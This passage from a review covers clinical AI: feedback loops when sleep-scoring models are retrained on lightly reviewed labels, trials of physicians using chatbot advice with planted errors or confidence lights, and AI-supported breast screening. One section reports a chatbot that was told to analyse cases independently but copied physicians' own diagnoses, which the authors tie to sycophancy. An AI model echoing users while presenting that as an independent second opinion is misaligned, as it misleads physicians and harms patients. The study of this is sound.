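For deep sleep (N3), however, the model agreed more closely with the first scorer than with the second. The F1 score between the first scorer and the model was 0.58 on the difficult recordings and 0.81 on the other ten. It was 0.39 and 0.54 between the second scorer and the model, and 0.36 and 0.52 between the two people. This matches the second row of the table. The first scorer had labelled some of the training data, and the model seems to have learned that person's way of scoring N3, or one shared across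 the centre. The researchers conclude that the model does not appear to be overfitted, because its overall agreement with the second scorer was just as good. That conclusion is reasonable for the night as a whole but too favourable for N3, so laboratories should compare agreement stage by stage.

### From the clinician's screen to the training set

Suppose the software labels epoch 412 as N2, and the technologist sees enough slow waves to change it to N3. The physician signs the report, and the laboratory archives the recording with its final labels. Some months later, a developer gathers the archived recordings and fine-tunes the model on them. Nasiri and colleagues recommend such updates quarterly, yearly, or whenever enough new labels have accumulated. Researchers use the term continual learning for training a model on new data as they arrive, instead of once on a fixed set. Each round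 risks making the model forget what it learned earlier, especially if the developer uses only the latest recordings.

The archive shows N3 for epoch 412, which the technologist corrected, and N2 for epoch 413, which the technologist left unchanged. The technologist certainly made a decision about epoch 412, but may have either examined and approved epoch 413 or scrolled past it. Fine-tuning gives both labels the same weight.

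Review by a second person creates the same uncertainty even when a human does the first scoring. In the largest set of recordings behind *CAISR*, 15,003 nights from Massachusetts General Hospital, one of seven technicians scored each night and a physician then edited the scoring "as considered needed". Both the technician and the physician may have approved an unedited label, or only the technician may have.

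An example with invented figures shows how unexamined labels distort a laboratory's view of its software. Suppose each of 1,000 epochs has a correct label that a careful panel could establish, and the model gets 200 wrong. Reviewers examine 120 of these errors (60%) and correct 96 of those (80%). They never change a correct label to a wrong one.

| Of 1,000 epochs | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's label was right | 800 |
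| Wrong, and the reviewer fixed it | 96 |
| Wrong, and the reviewer looked but left it | 24 |
| Wrong, and nobody looked | 80 |

The final record still contains 24 + 80 = 104 wrong labels, or 10.4%. If the laboratory checks the model against this corrected record, the two differ only on the 96 epochs that someone changed. The model then appears 90.4% accurate, although its real accuracy is 80%.

Less careful review would make the model look better. If reviewers reached only 30% of the errors, they would fix 48, and the model's apparent accuracy would rise to 95.2% while the share of wrong labels in the record rose to 15.2%. A manager who saw only the accuracy figure might decide the software needed less checking.

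Retraining on the corrected record could still help, since 10.4% of its labels are wrong compared with 20% of the model's own. But most of the remaining errors are ones the model makes with high confidence or reviewers find plausible, and these are likely to follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### When a model shapes its own training data

A model can affect the data later used to retrain it, creating a feedback loop that degrades its performance. Adam, Chang and colleagues described this danger for medicine in *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020) and returned to it in *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022). Others have since treated it mathematically, as in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024).

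In some loops, the model changes what happens to the patient. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that updating a risk score that guides treatment can then worsen its performance, even when the method of fitting the model improves. Suppose a score correctly identifies people at high risk of an emergency admission, and their doctors treat them early enough to prevent it. Such people will rarely be admitted in the new records, so a score refitted to those records may rate them as low risk. If doctors rely on the new score, these patients could lose the treatment that kept them well.

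The main danger with sleep scoring software is that it changes the labels, since it does not change the sleep it scores. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment on this with small photographs. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, and the model labelled either half or 80% of the samples. The model increasingly labelled images as dogs, and this bias grew faster when it supplied more of the labels. Yet overall accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model labelled half the samples and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%, because the training set was getting larger. A laboratory that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the bias.

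A simple calculation shows why the share of independent human labels matters so much. Suppose that in each round a fraction f of the training labels are the model's own, which nobody examined, and people supply the rest independently. Suppose also that the trained model labels b percentage points more epochs N2 than its training labels contain. This can easily happen, because a model follows a habit in its training labels more strictly than the scorer did. If m is the model's share of N2 and h is the human scorers' share, then after each round:

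new m = (1 − f) × h + f × old m + b

Over many rounds, m settles at h + b / (1 − f). If b is one percentage point, the excess of N2 settles at two points when half the labels are the model's own, five when 80% are, and 20 when 95% are. Real models will not have the same bias in every round, but the formula shows how a small bias can grow large when people examine few of the labels.

Selective checking also leaves the developer without a fair sample for measuring performance. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated models that advise doctors not to order a laboratory test when its result is easy to predict. If doctors always take the advice, there are no results for the cases in which the model was most confident. Uncertainty-guided review of sleep scoring likewise yields no clinician labels for the most confident cases. The researchers in the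 2022 study doubt that the share of alerts doctors accept can be used to correct the estimate, because acceptance probably depends on patient features that nobody recorded. They propose selecting cases using only the model's output and a random number generator, so that developers know the probability of seeing each label.

### Safeguards

The same principle supports the most useful safeguard: having someone score a random sample of routine epochs without seeing the software's labels or the final ones. In the invented example, a perfect auditor would find that the final record was right for 89.6% of epochs and the model for 80%. The model's figure would be the same however careless the routine review had been. Real auditors sometimes disagree even with good labels, so a laboratory should have two people score part of the sample and use their agreement as a benchmark, as in the Parkinson's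 study.

To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within two percentage points, a laboratory needs an auditor to score around 1,500 epochs. This would take two to four hours at the five to ten seconds per epoch that Hwang and colleagues' technician reported. In practice it would take longer, because the auditor must also look at neighbouring epochs, and the sample should cover many nights, since epochs from the same night tend to share the same errors.

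Some auditors should come from another laboratory. In *CAISR*, three technicians at the Boston laboratory agreed closely with one another on leg movements, with a kappa of 0.87. Members of the research team then relabelled the recordings in several careful rounds. The technicians' median kappa with the new labels was only 0.41, while the program, which follows fixed rules, reached 0.89. The same team had developed the program, so the program and the new labels may reflect the same reading of the rules. Even so, an auditor who shared the technicians' habits would have approved their work, and a model fine-tuned on it would have learned to miss the same movements.

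A fixed external test set can reveal forgetting. It should contain recordings from several other centres, preferably with more than one scorer per night, and the developer must keep it out of all training. The Bern results are the best evidence for this precaution, because every local measurement improved while performance on the public datasets fell by 6.3 points. The set loses its value if developers try dozens of versions and keep whichever scores best on it, because that fits the model to the test.

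The case for keeping logs and being able to restore an earlier model rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A useful log would record the software's version, its original label and probability, whether the epoch appeared on the reviewer's screen and for how long, and who changed the label. A developer could then give less weight to labels that nobody seems to have examined, or remove one technologist's corrections if an audit finds them unreliable. Training only on the labels that people changed would be a mistake, because the model would be trained only on cases it had got wrong and might stop assigning N2 to epochs where N2 was usually right. The training data also needs to include labels that someone examined and approved.

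Before switching to an updated model, the laboratory should run it alongside the earlier version on the same nights, and it should keep the earlier version in working order. Some updates also need a regulator's approval. An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce new errors. If accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, the update may have corrected 80 epochs in every 1,000 and spoiled 50 that were previously correct. Technologists who have learned where the old version goes wrong will not expect the new mistakes. Researchers have begun to study this problem in models that rank patients by risk. Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, evaluate updates by how compatible the new ranking is with the old one, and *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines which patients change places.

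If an audit or the external test set shows that an update has made scoring worse, restoring the old version protects only future patients. The laboratory also has to find the nights the withdrawn version scored, check any reports that may have depended on its errors, and keep those nights out of the next training set until someone has rescored them.

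## Trials of chatbot advice to physicians: planted errors, warnings and the order of opinions

A chatbot can suggest any diagnosis and support it with a fluent written argument, whereas sleep software only chooses between five stages. Several randomised trials have tested how physicians handle advice from large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In two trials in Pakistan, the advice contained planted errors, like the sleep stages in the ScoreCraft study. A US trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), compared physicians who saw the model's advice before giving their own opinion with physicians who gave their opinion first.

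### The first Lahore trial

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran the first Pakistani trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's suggestions.

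The researchers offered half the physicians unaltered suggestions. For the other half, they put errors into three of the six suggestions. LUMS's trial record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

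Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. An earlier registration, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. For each case, the participant names three possible diagnoses. Each diagnosis earns one point if it is plausible, up to two for the findings that support it and up to two for the findings against it. The participant then chooses a top diagnosis and proposes next steps. If the top diagnosis and the next steps earn up to two points each, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, the maximum per case is 3 × 5 + 2 + 2 = 19.

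Most of the score therefore reflects the reasoning. A physician could list three plausible diagnoses with perfect evidence, choose the wrong one, propose useless next steps and still get 15 out of 19 points (79%). The researchers reported the accuracy of the top diagnosis separately.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
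| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than these averages. If the means cover all six cases, as the registered plan suggests, and the groups did equally well on the three with correct advice, a gap of 14 percentage points overall means a gap of 28 on the three altered cases, or about five of the 19 points available. The top diagnosis and next steps carry only four of those 19 points, so the wrong advice must also have affected which diagnoses the physicians considered or what evidence they listed. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the gap on the altered cases among those who did would be about 40 percentage points.

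But the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of helpful advice. Suppose unaided physicians would score 75% on the altered cases, while physicians with correct advice score 85% and those with wrong advice 57%. Of the 28-point gap, 18 points would be harm from the wrong advice, and 10 would be the benefit of correct advice that the second group didn't get. In a summary of a talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), Qazi describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group.

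Qazi's summary mentions an earlier trial in which training in the use of AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The physicians in the 2025 trial had such training and still did worse with flawed advice. They might have done even worse without it, but the 2025 trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Automation bias or bad information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial does not isolate automation bias, because wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident but wrong opinion can also mislead a physician.

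To meet this objection, the researchers would need one group that receives the same wrong suggestions, in the same words, presented as an experienced colleague's opinion, and another that receives no suggestions. Suppose scores on the altered cases were 75% with no advice, 62% with a colleague's wrong advice and 57% with the chatbot's. Wrong advice from a colleague would have lowered scores by 13 points, and attributing it to a chatbot would have lowered them by another five.

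Gaube and colleagues made part of this comparison in their chest X-ray experiment. Labelling the advice as AI or human made no significant difference to accuracy. Among the internal and emergency medicine physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis every time their advice was wrong, and 17% rejected all the wrong advice. This supports the objection, although a short note about an X-ray may be less persuasive than a chatbot's full argument. Gaube and colleagues also suggested that physicians might over-rely on advice less if they had to request it. The Lahore physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but the errors still lowered their scores.

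One possible reply is that physicians can show automation bias without trusting a machine more than a colleague. On that view, the more important missing group is physicians working without advice. A hospital considering a chatbot also has to count the harm from the chatbot's errors, even if a colleague's errors would do as much harm.

The choice of remedy still depends on the cause. If physicians trust chatbots too much, telling them how often the chatbot is wrong should help. If any plausible suggestion narrows their thinking, having them form their own opinion before they see the chatbot's may help more. Later trials provide evidence on both remedies.

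### A traffic light for each suggestion

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning designed as a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups were offered the same suggestions, three of which contained planted errors, but only one group saw the warning.

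LUMS describes the nudge's two parts in the trial's registration. Physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the advice panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below this, a coloured light showed how much confidence the particular suggestion deserved. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the suggestion, and the researchers averaged the ratings to set the colour. They used several models because a single model's estimate of its own reliability may be wrong.

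The light was red if the average of the three models' confidence ratings was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and give a red light, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 95% would average about 98% and give an orange one. A green light required all three models to be completely confident, and even then the physician saw a standard safety warning.

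Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval is wide. The trial also cannot show which part of the nudge helped, because the same physicians saw both parts. A third group shown only the accuracy figure would have shown whether a simple reminder is enough.

The average gain also combines cases with wrong and correct advice, and the balance between them matters for routine use. The overall gain of 7.6 points could come from a gain of 15.2 on the three wrong suggestions and no change on the three correct ones. It could also come from a gain of 20.2 on the wrong ones and a loss of 5 on the correct ones, if the warnings made physicians doubt good advice. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the nudge would raise the average score by about 1.5 points in the first situation and lower it by about 2.5 in the second.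 The registered plan includes comparing the nudge's effect under different colours, which would help to tell these situations apart.

#### When the light is wrong

If a confidence signal shows a red light on correct advice, the physician may reject the advice or at least spend time checking it. A green or orange light on wrong advice may be more dangerous, because it gives the physician another reason to accept the error.

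A larger share of alarms are false when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 suggestions.

| | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, suggestion wrong | 400 | 80 |
| Red light, suggestion correct | 50 | 90 |
| No red light, suggestion wrong | 100 | 20 |
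| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 47% |

The signal is equally good in both columns, but in the second column more than half of its red lights are false alarms. Physicians who saw that many false alarms might start to ignore the red lights.

The signal may also work better on planted errors than on a chatbot's own. The researchers altered the advice by hand, so another model that reads the same case may well detect the error. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, because the case is misleading or the medical literature is thin, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate the advice highly. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was from the same generation of models as the chatbot that supplied the advice.

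Researchers could measure the danger by putting a green light on a few wrong suggestions and a red one on a few correct ones. This would also show why the nudge works. The lights help identify wrong suggestions, so scores could rise even if physicians relied on the colour as uncritically as others rely on the chatbot.

### Who gives the first opinion

Everett and colleagues studied the order of opinions with 70 American physicians, almost all of them in internal medicine and about half still in specialist training. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had adapted through written instructions alone. They had an hour to complete as many of six written cases as they could, and the final analysis covered 254 completed cases.

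In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the program and could read its five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with the help of ordinary sources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the program's analysis, and revised or kept their answers. The program also produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and physicians could discuss the case with it.

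| Source of the answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to the AI's median of 89.5%. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the top diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. Average time per case was similar, at about ten and a half minutes with AI first and eleven and a half with AI second.

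The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so these physicians had two attempts at each case. Some of their improvement could have come from reconsidering the case. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show how much. After revision, the score for the top diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to an ordinary LLM did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the better result in their trial. The design may have helped, but greater familiarity with generative AI could also account for some of the gain, since 32% of physicians in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in the later one.

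#### A second opinion that repeats the first

The program had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the facilitator noticed during the sessions that it did not always do so. Everett and colleagues then compared 29 sets of physicians' first answers with the program's analyses from both groups. The program's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not been given the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

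The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 48%. The program's list held five diagnoses, so including all three of the physician's left room for only two others. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards answers people like.

A physician who doesn't know about this influence could mistake matching recommendations for independent confirmation. In the survey after the trial, 97% of the AI-second group agreed that the recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have been misplaced, since the list was part of the program's input.

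The software could prevent this by sending the model only the case, storing its analysis, and only then giving it the physician's answers. Instructing the model to ignore the answers would leave them in its input, where it could still copy them. The physician would still commit to an opinion first, and the second opinion would be independent.

#### Which order is safer when the advice is wrong

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors. On average, the AI scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so physicians who followed it closely would tend to do well. Their trial therefore provides little evidence about which order better protects physicians against wrong advice.

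In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published a study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations written by an LLM raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who had less practice, deferred to wrong advice more often.

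That is a much better result for physicians than the one from Lahore. The tasks differed, and physicians may find it easier to check an explanation against a picture of the skin than against a page of symptoms and test results. But even physicians were more likely to defer to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation.

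Greater deference to the AI helps when its advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the better order depends partly on how often the AI errs. Suppose that seeing the AI's opinion first, instead of second, raises a physician's score by 3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 when the AI is wrong. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, seeing the AI's opinion first raises the average score by about 2 points. If half the suggestions are wrong, it lowers the average by 6 points. The two orders give the same average when one suggestion in six is wrong.

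An average like this treats all errors alike, but a hospital would care more about a missed heart attack than about a poorly argued list of diagnoses. For serious or unusual cases, there is a good argument for having the physician answer first, even if the average score is slightly lower. Answering first also leaves a record of the unaided judgement, as in the Esslingen arousal study.

### What written cases leave out

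Planting errors lets researchers know when the advice is wrong, but a study with a few dozen physicians needs many errors to measure an effect. Half the suggestions given to the Lahore physicians who received planted errors were wrong, which is probably far above the rate for competent software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise warns against directly applying figures to practice from an experiment that gave radiologists wrong suggestions.

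As with prescribing alerts, advice can help overall even when some of it is wrong. The invented scores from earlier were 85% with correct advice, 57% with wrong advice and 75% with none. If a fraction e of the suggestions is wrong, the average score with advice is 85 − 28e, which stays above 75 until e reaches about 0.36. On these figures, a chatbot that was wrong in one case out of ten would raise the average score by about 7 points, but it would still harm the patients whose cases it got wrong.

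A high error rate may also make physicians more careful. A physician who notices two bad suggestions in the first four cases will probably examine the last two more closely, while one who has seen 50 good suggestions in a row has less reason to check the next. The Lahore trials could therefore understate the harm from each error, even though they greatly overstate how often errors occur.

The chatbot's own mistakes may also look different from planted ones. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the chatbot stated that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. One physician noticed and corrected it. Because this error was not planted, the trial did not measure how many other physicians missed it or whether it affected their diagnoses.

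Whoever writes a case has also done some of the physician's work by choosing which symptoms, findings and test results to include. In a clinic, unlike in these trials, a physician who doubts a suggestion can ask the patient another question or order a test, and may learn within days that the first diagnosis was wrong. But an early wrong suggestion can also influence which questions the physician asks, so that the finding that would have exposed the error never comes up. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to clinic conditions by giving physicians suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient.

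Evidence from real patients is more reassuring but hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers compared clinical notes written by physicians with and without its help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

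That seems too strong. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, notes written with and without its help would look alike even if some physicians had copied it. A few copied errors among many ordinary consultations would be unlikely to show up in an overall comparison. Researchers would have to find the cases where the chatbot was wrong and compare the notes on those patients with notes on similar patients whose physicians had no help from it.

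Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the others in these trials. The effect of a planted error depends little on how good the original model was, so the Lahore results on planted errors may still be relevant. The benefit of correct advice and the rate of real errors are more likely to have changed. The fall in first-time users between the two American trials suggests that physicians have changed too. With more experience, they may learn where chatbots tend to go wrong, or they may get used to good answers and check less.

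## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy: workflow, errors and skill

The chatbot trials used written cases, but radiologists and endoscopists already use AI on large numbers of real patients, so researchers can compare experiments on individual readers with results from whole clinics. Wrong advice from the AI misled even very experienced radiologists in the experiments. In the largest clinical trial, screening with AI found more cancers with far less work.

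### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category for the following shares of mammograms:

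| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored less than three points apart when the suggestions were correct, but the most experienced group scored about 26 points higher than the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. A department with reliable software might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists until the software made a mistake.

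As in the Lahore trials, nobody worked without advice, so the gap between the columns is not all harm from wrong suggestions.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

In a later experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with prompts from a real commercial program. The researchers had deliberately included many of the program's errors. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something suspicious on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

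On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Differences in difficulty cannot explain this, because the cases were the same. On the 14 false alarms, the readers' specificity (the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% with AI.

Surprisingly, readers were less likely to suspect cancer when the AI gave false alarms. Each prompt came with a score, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three prompts, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to suspect cancer in the second session, which would both lower sensitivity and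 raise specificity. If so, they should also have caught fewer of the 26 cancers that the program marked correctly.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, which the researchers interpret as reduced search effort. But this change is small compared with the 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

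Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the result makes sense because an expert can inspect a false mark and reject it. When the AI misses an aneurysm, there is no mark to prompt a second look.

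Software can also direct attention usefully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift in attention could be harmful if the AI fails to mark the area containing the cancer.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

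Reader experiments cannot show how a whole screening programme will perform. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that American clinics widely adopted an older generation of detection software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (double reading). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with a workflow in which software helped determine how many radiologists should read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of the two workflows.

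In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. The score determined what happened next:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | One | No |
| 8 or 9 (intermediate) | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes |
| Highest 1% (extra high) | Two, told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | Yes |

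The radiologist could see the risk score from the start, in the list of examinations and beside the images. The marks were hidden at first, and the radiologist had instructions to turn them on only at the end of the reading. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

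Hernström and colleagues displayed the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". The scores should lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women from the low-score group, where they know cancer is rare, and to miss fewer cancers in the high-score group, where they know it is more common. The trial deliberately used the same influence that reader experiments treat as a danger.

The program flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, overruling the program about 400 times.

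### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, adding two years of follow-up to Hernström and colleagues' figures. The results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

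| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, the AI group had 29% more detected cancers and 44% fewer readings. Recalling 83 more women led to 76 more cancer diagnoses, which is a very good yield. Reading time may not have fallen by the same proportion as the number of readings, because prompts take time to check. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Most women in MASAI had low scores and therefore no prompts, so the time saved was probably still large.

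Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome. The researchers wanted to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. They succeeded, because the rate was 12% lower and the 95% confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, stayed under that limit. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* makes a stronger claim, "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

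The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that screening detected, which was 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more. Some of these may be due to chance, others are probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, and a few might never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers detected at screening, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those confined to the milk ducts). This suggests that harmless cancers were a minor part of the increase. The next screening round will provide better evidence. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, plans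 to study it.

### Why the workflow did well with fallible readers

As with prescribing alerts, advice that is usually right can help overall even if its errors mislead people. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the software missed 35% of the cancers in the test set, and a missing mark lowered a reader's chance of catching a cancer by 32 percentage points. To make up for that harm, correct marks would have to raise detection of the marked cancers by about 17 points (0.35 × 32 / 0.65). If the software missed 10% of cancers and a missing mark had the same effect, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough.

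MASAI also concentrated radiologists' time where most cancers were likely to be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected in another group of women. If screening detects cancer in six women per 1,000, and a tenth of women get the top score, about one woman in 19 with that score has a detectable cancer. Among the other women, about one in 1,160 does, so a second reading of their mammograms would rarely find a cancer.

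The software was much less reliable for interval cancers, giving the top score to only 45.0% of them. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening. But when a cancer is visible and the software gives it a low score, that one error weakens two safeguards, because the second radiologist is removed and the remaining one sees a score indicating that cancer is unlikely. The trial's totals show that gains elsewhere at least made up for any such losses, but a woman whose cancer received a low score may still have been worse off. Lång's team is now reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original images.

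The trial compared two complete workflows, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the visible scores, the marks, the second reading of high-risk cases or the instruction about extra-high scores. Other studies suggest that these details matter. According to Hernström and colleagues, two prospective studies that added AI to a single radiologist's reading found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. In the Swedish one, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software sent high-scoring cases straight to a joint discussion. Showing radiologists the scores and marks may explain MASAI's larger gain, but ScreenTrustCAD also used different software.

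Lång's team is running the software on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists in the two groups performed on low-risk and high-risk examinations. This will help, but for low scores the groups differ both in the number of readers and in whether the readers knew the score. A trial that randomly hid the score from half of the single readers would separate the effect of knowing the score from the effect of the number of readers.

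The radiologists' experience may also have mattered, since all but two of the 16 had been reading screening mammograms for more than five years. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that less experienced radiologists might do worse when they are the only reader of a mammogram with a misleading score.

### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

MASAI measured how well radiologists worked with AI. A Polish study examined how well doctors worked without it after they had started using it.

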